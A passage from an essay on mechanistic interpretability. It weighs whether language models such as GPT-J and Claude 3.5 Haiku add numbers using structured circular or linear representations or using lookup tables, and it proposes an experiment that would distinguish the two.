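If 90% of answers were instead wrong at random, the shifted labels would fit only about 1% of sums, so the ordinary ones would still fit better. The state after 28 + 39 would be a poor guide even to the last digit, since only about 18% of answers would end in the right one. Errors could also be larger than 10. We can therefore infer little about content from the error rate unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

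### Would a lookup table do as well?

Several of these views assume that the network succeeds because its structure matches arithmetic. Williams warns that a match between internal states and the world can be a coincidence that explains nothing about a system's behaviour. A lookup table for sums would be an example if its states happened to lie in numerical order.

The evidence on heuristic neurons counts against the idea that the model stores a separate answer for every sum. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons with a label such as "first operand is even", accuracy generally fell more on prompts that fitted the label than on others. If the model stored each answer separately, we would have no reason to expect sums with an even first operand to depend on the same neurons.

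A network that combines small tables, with entries like the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is harder to rule out. A hundred entries would cover the last digits of all 10,000 sums, and a rough estimate of size could supply the other digits. Such a network would use some of the structure of arithmetic, since its entries have to agree with addition modulo 10. But the arrangement of its digit states wouldn't matter, because we could swap the states for 6 and 7 throughout, change the table to match, and get the same answers.

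The best evidence for causal sensitivity, one of Williams's two tests, is that Feucht and colleagues steered answers about months using circles found with sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark's control with shuffled numbers is less helpful. It shows that GPT-J needs the right state for each number, but a lookup table would also fail if given the wrong state.

Removing neurons doesn't directly test success relevance, because it removes states instead of changing the relations among them. GPT-J's activations fit a number line almost perfectly, but adding along that line usually gives the wrong answer, so even this close match can't explain the model's success by itself.

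The case is much stronger for local patterns. In the simplified example of 226 - 68, removing one neuron was enough to make 158 tie with 168. It matters there whether "from 150 to 180" and "ends in 8" are true of the result, but the order of the number states doesn't matter.

The carry errors that Wen and colleagues studied in Qwen3-4B are the strongest evidence that success depends on something more continuous than a plain table. The errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, and we would have no reason to expect this if the model used a plain table. However, this evidence concerns only one small model's estimate of the carry.

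A further experiment could test whether a network adds by table or by rotation. Suppose we move the state for each operand three tenths of the way towards the next number on a circle. A network that identifies each operand separately and looks up the sum in a table would still give the right answer. A network that rotates one state by the other would add the two displacements, end up six tenths of a step too far, and round to a sum that is one too high.
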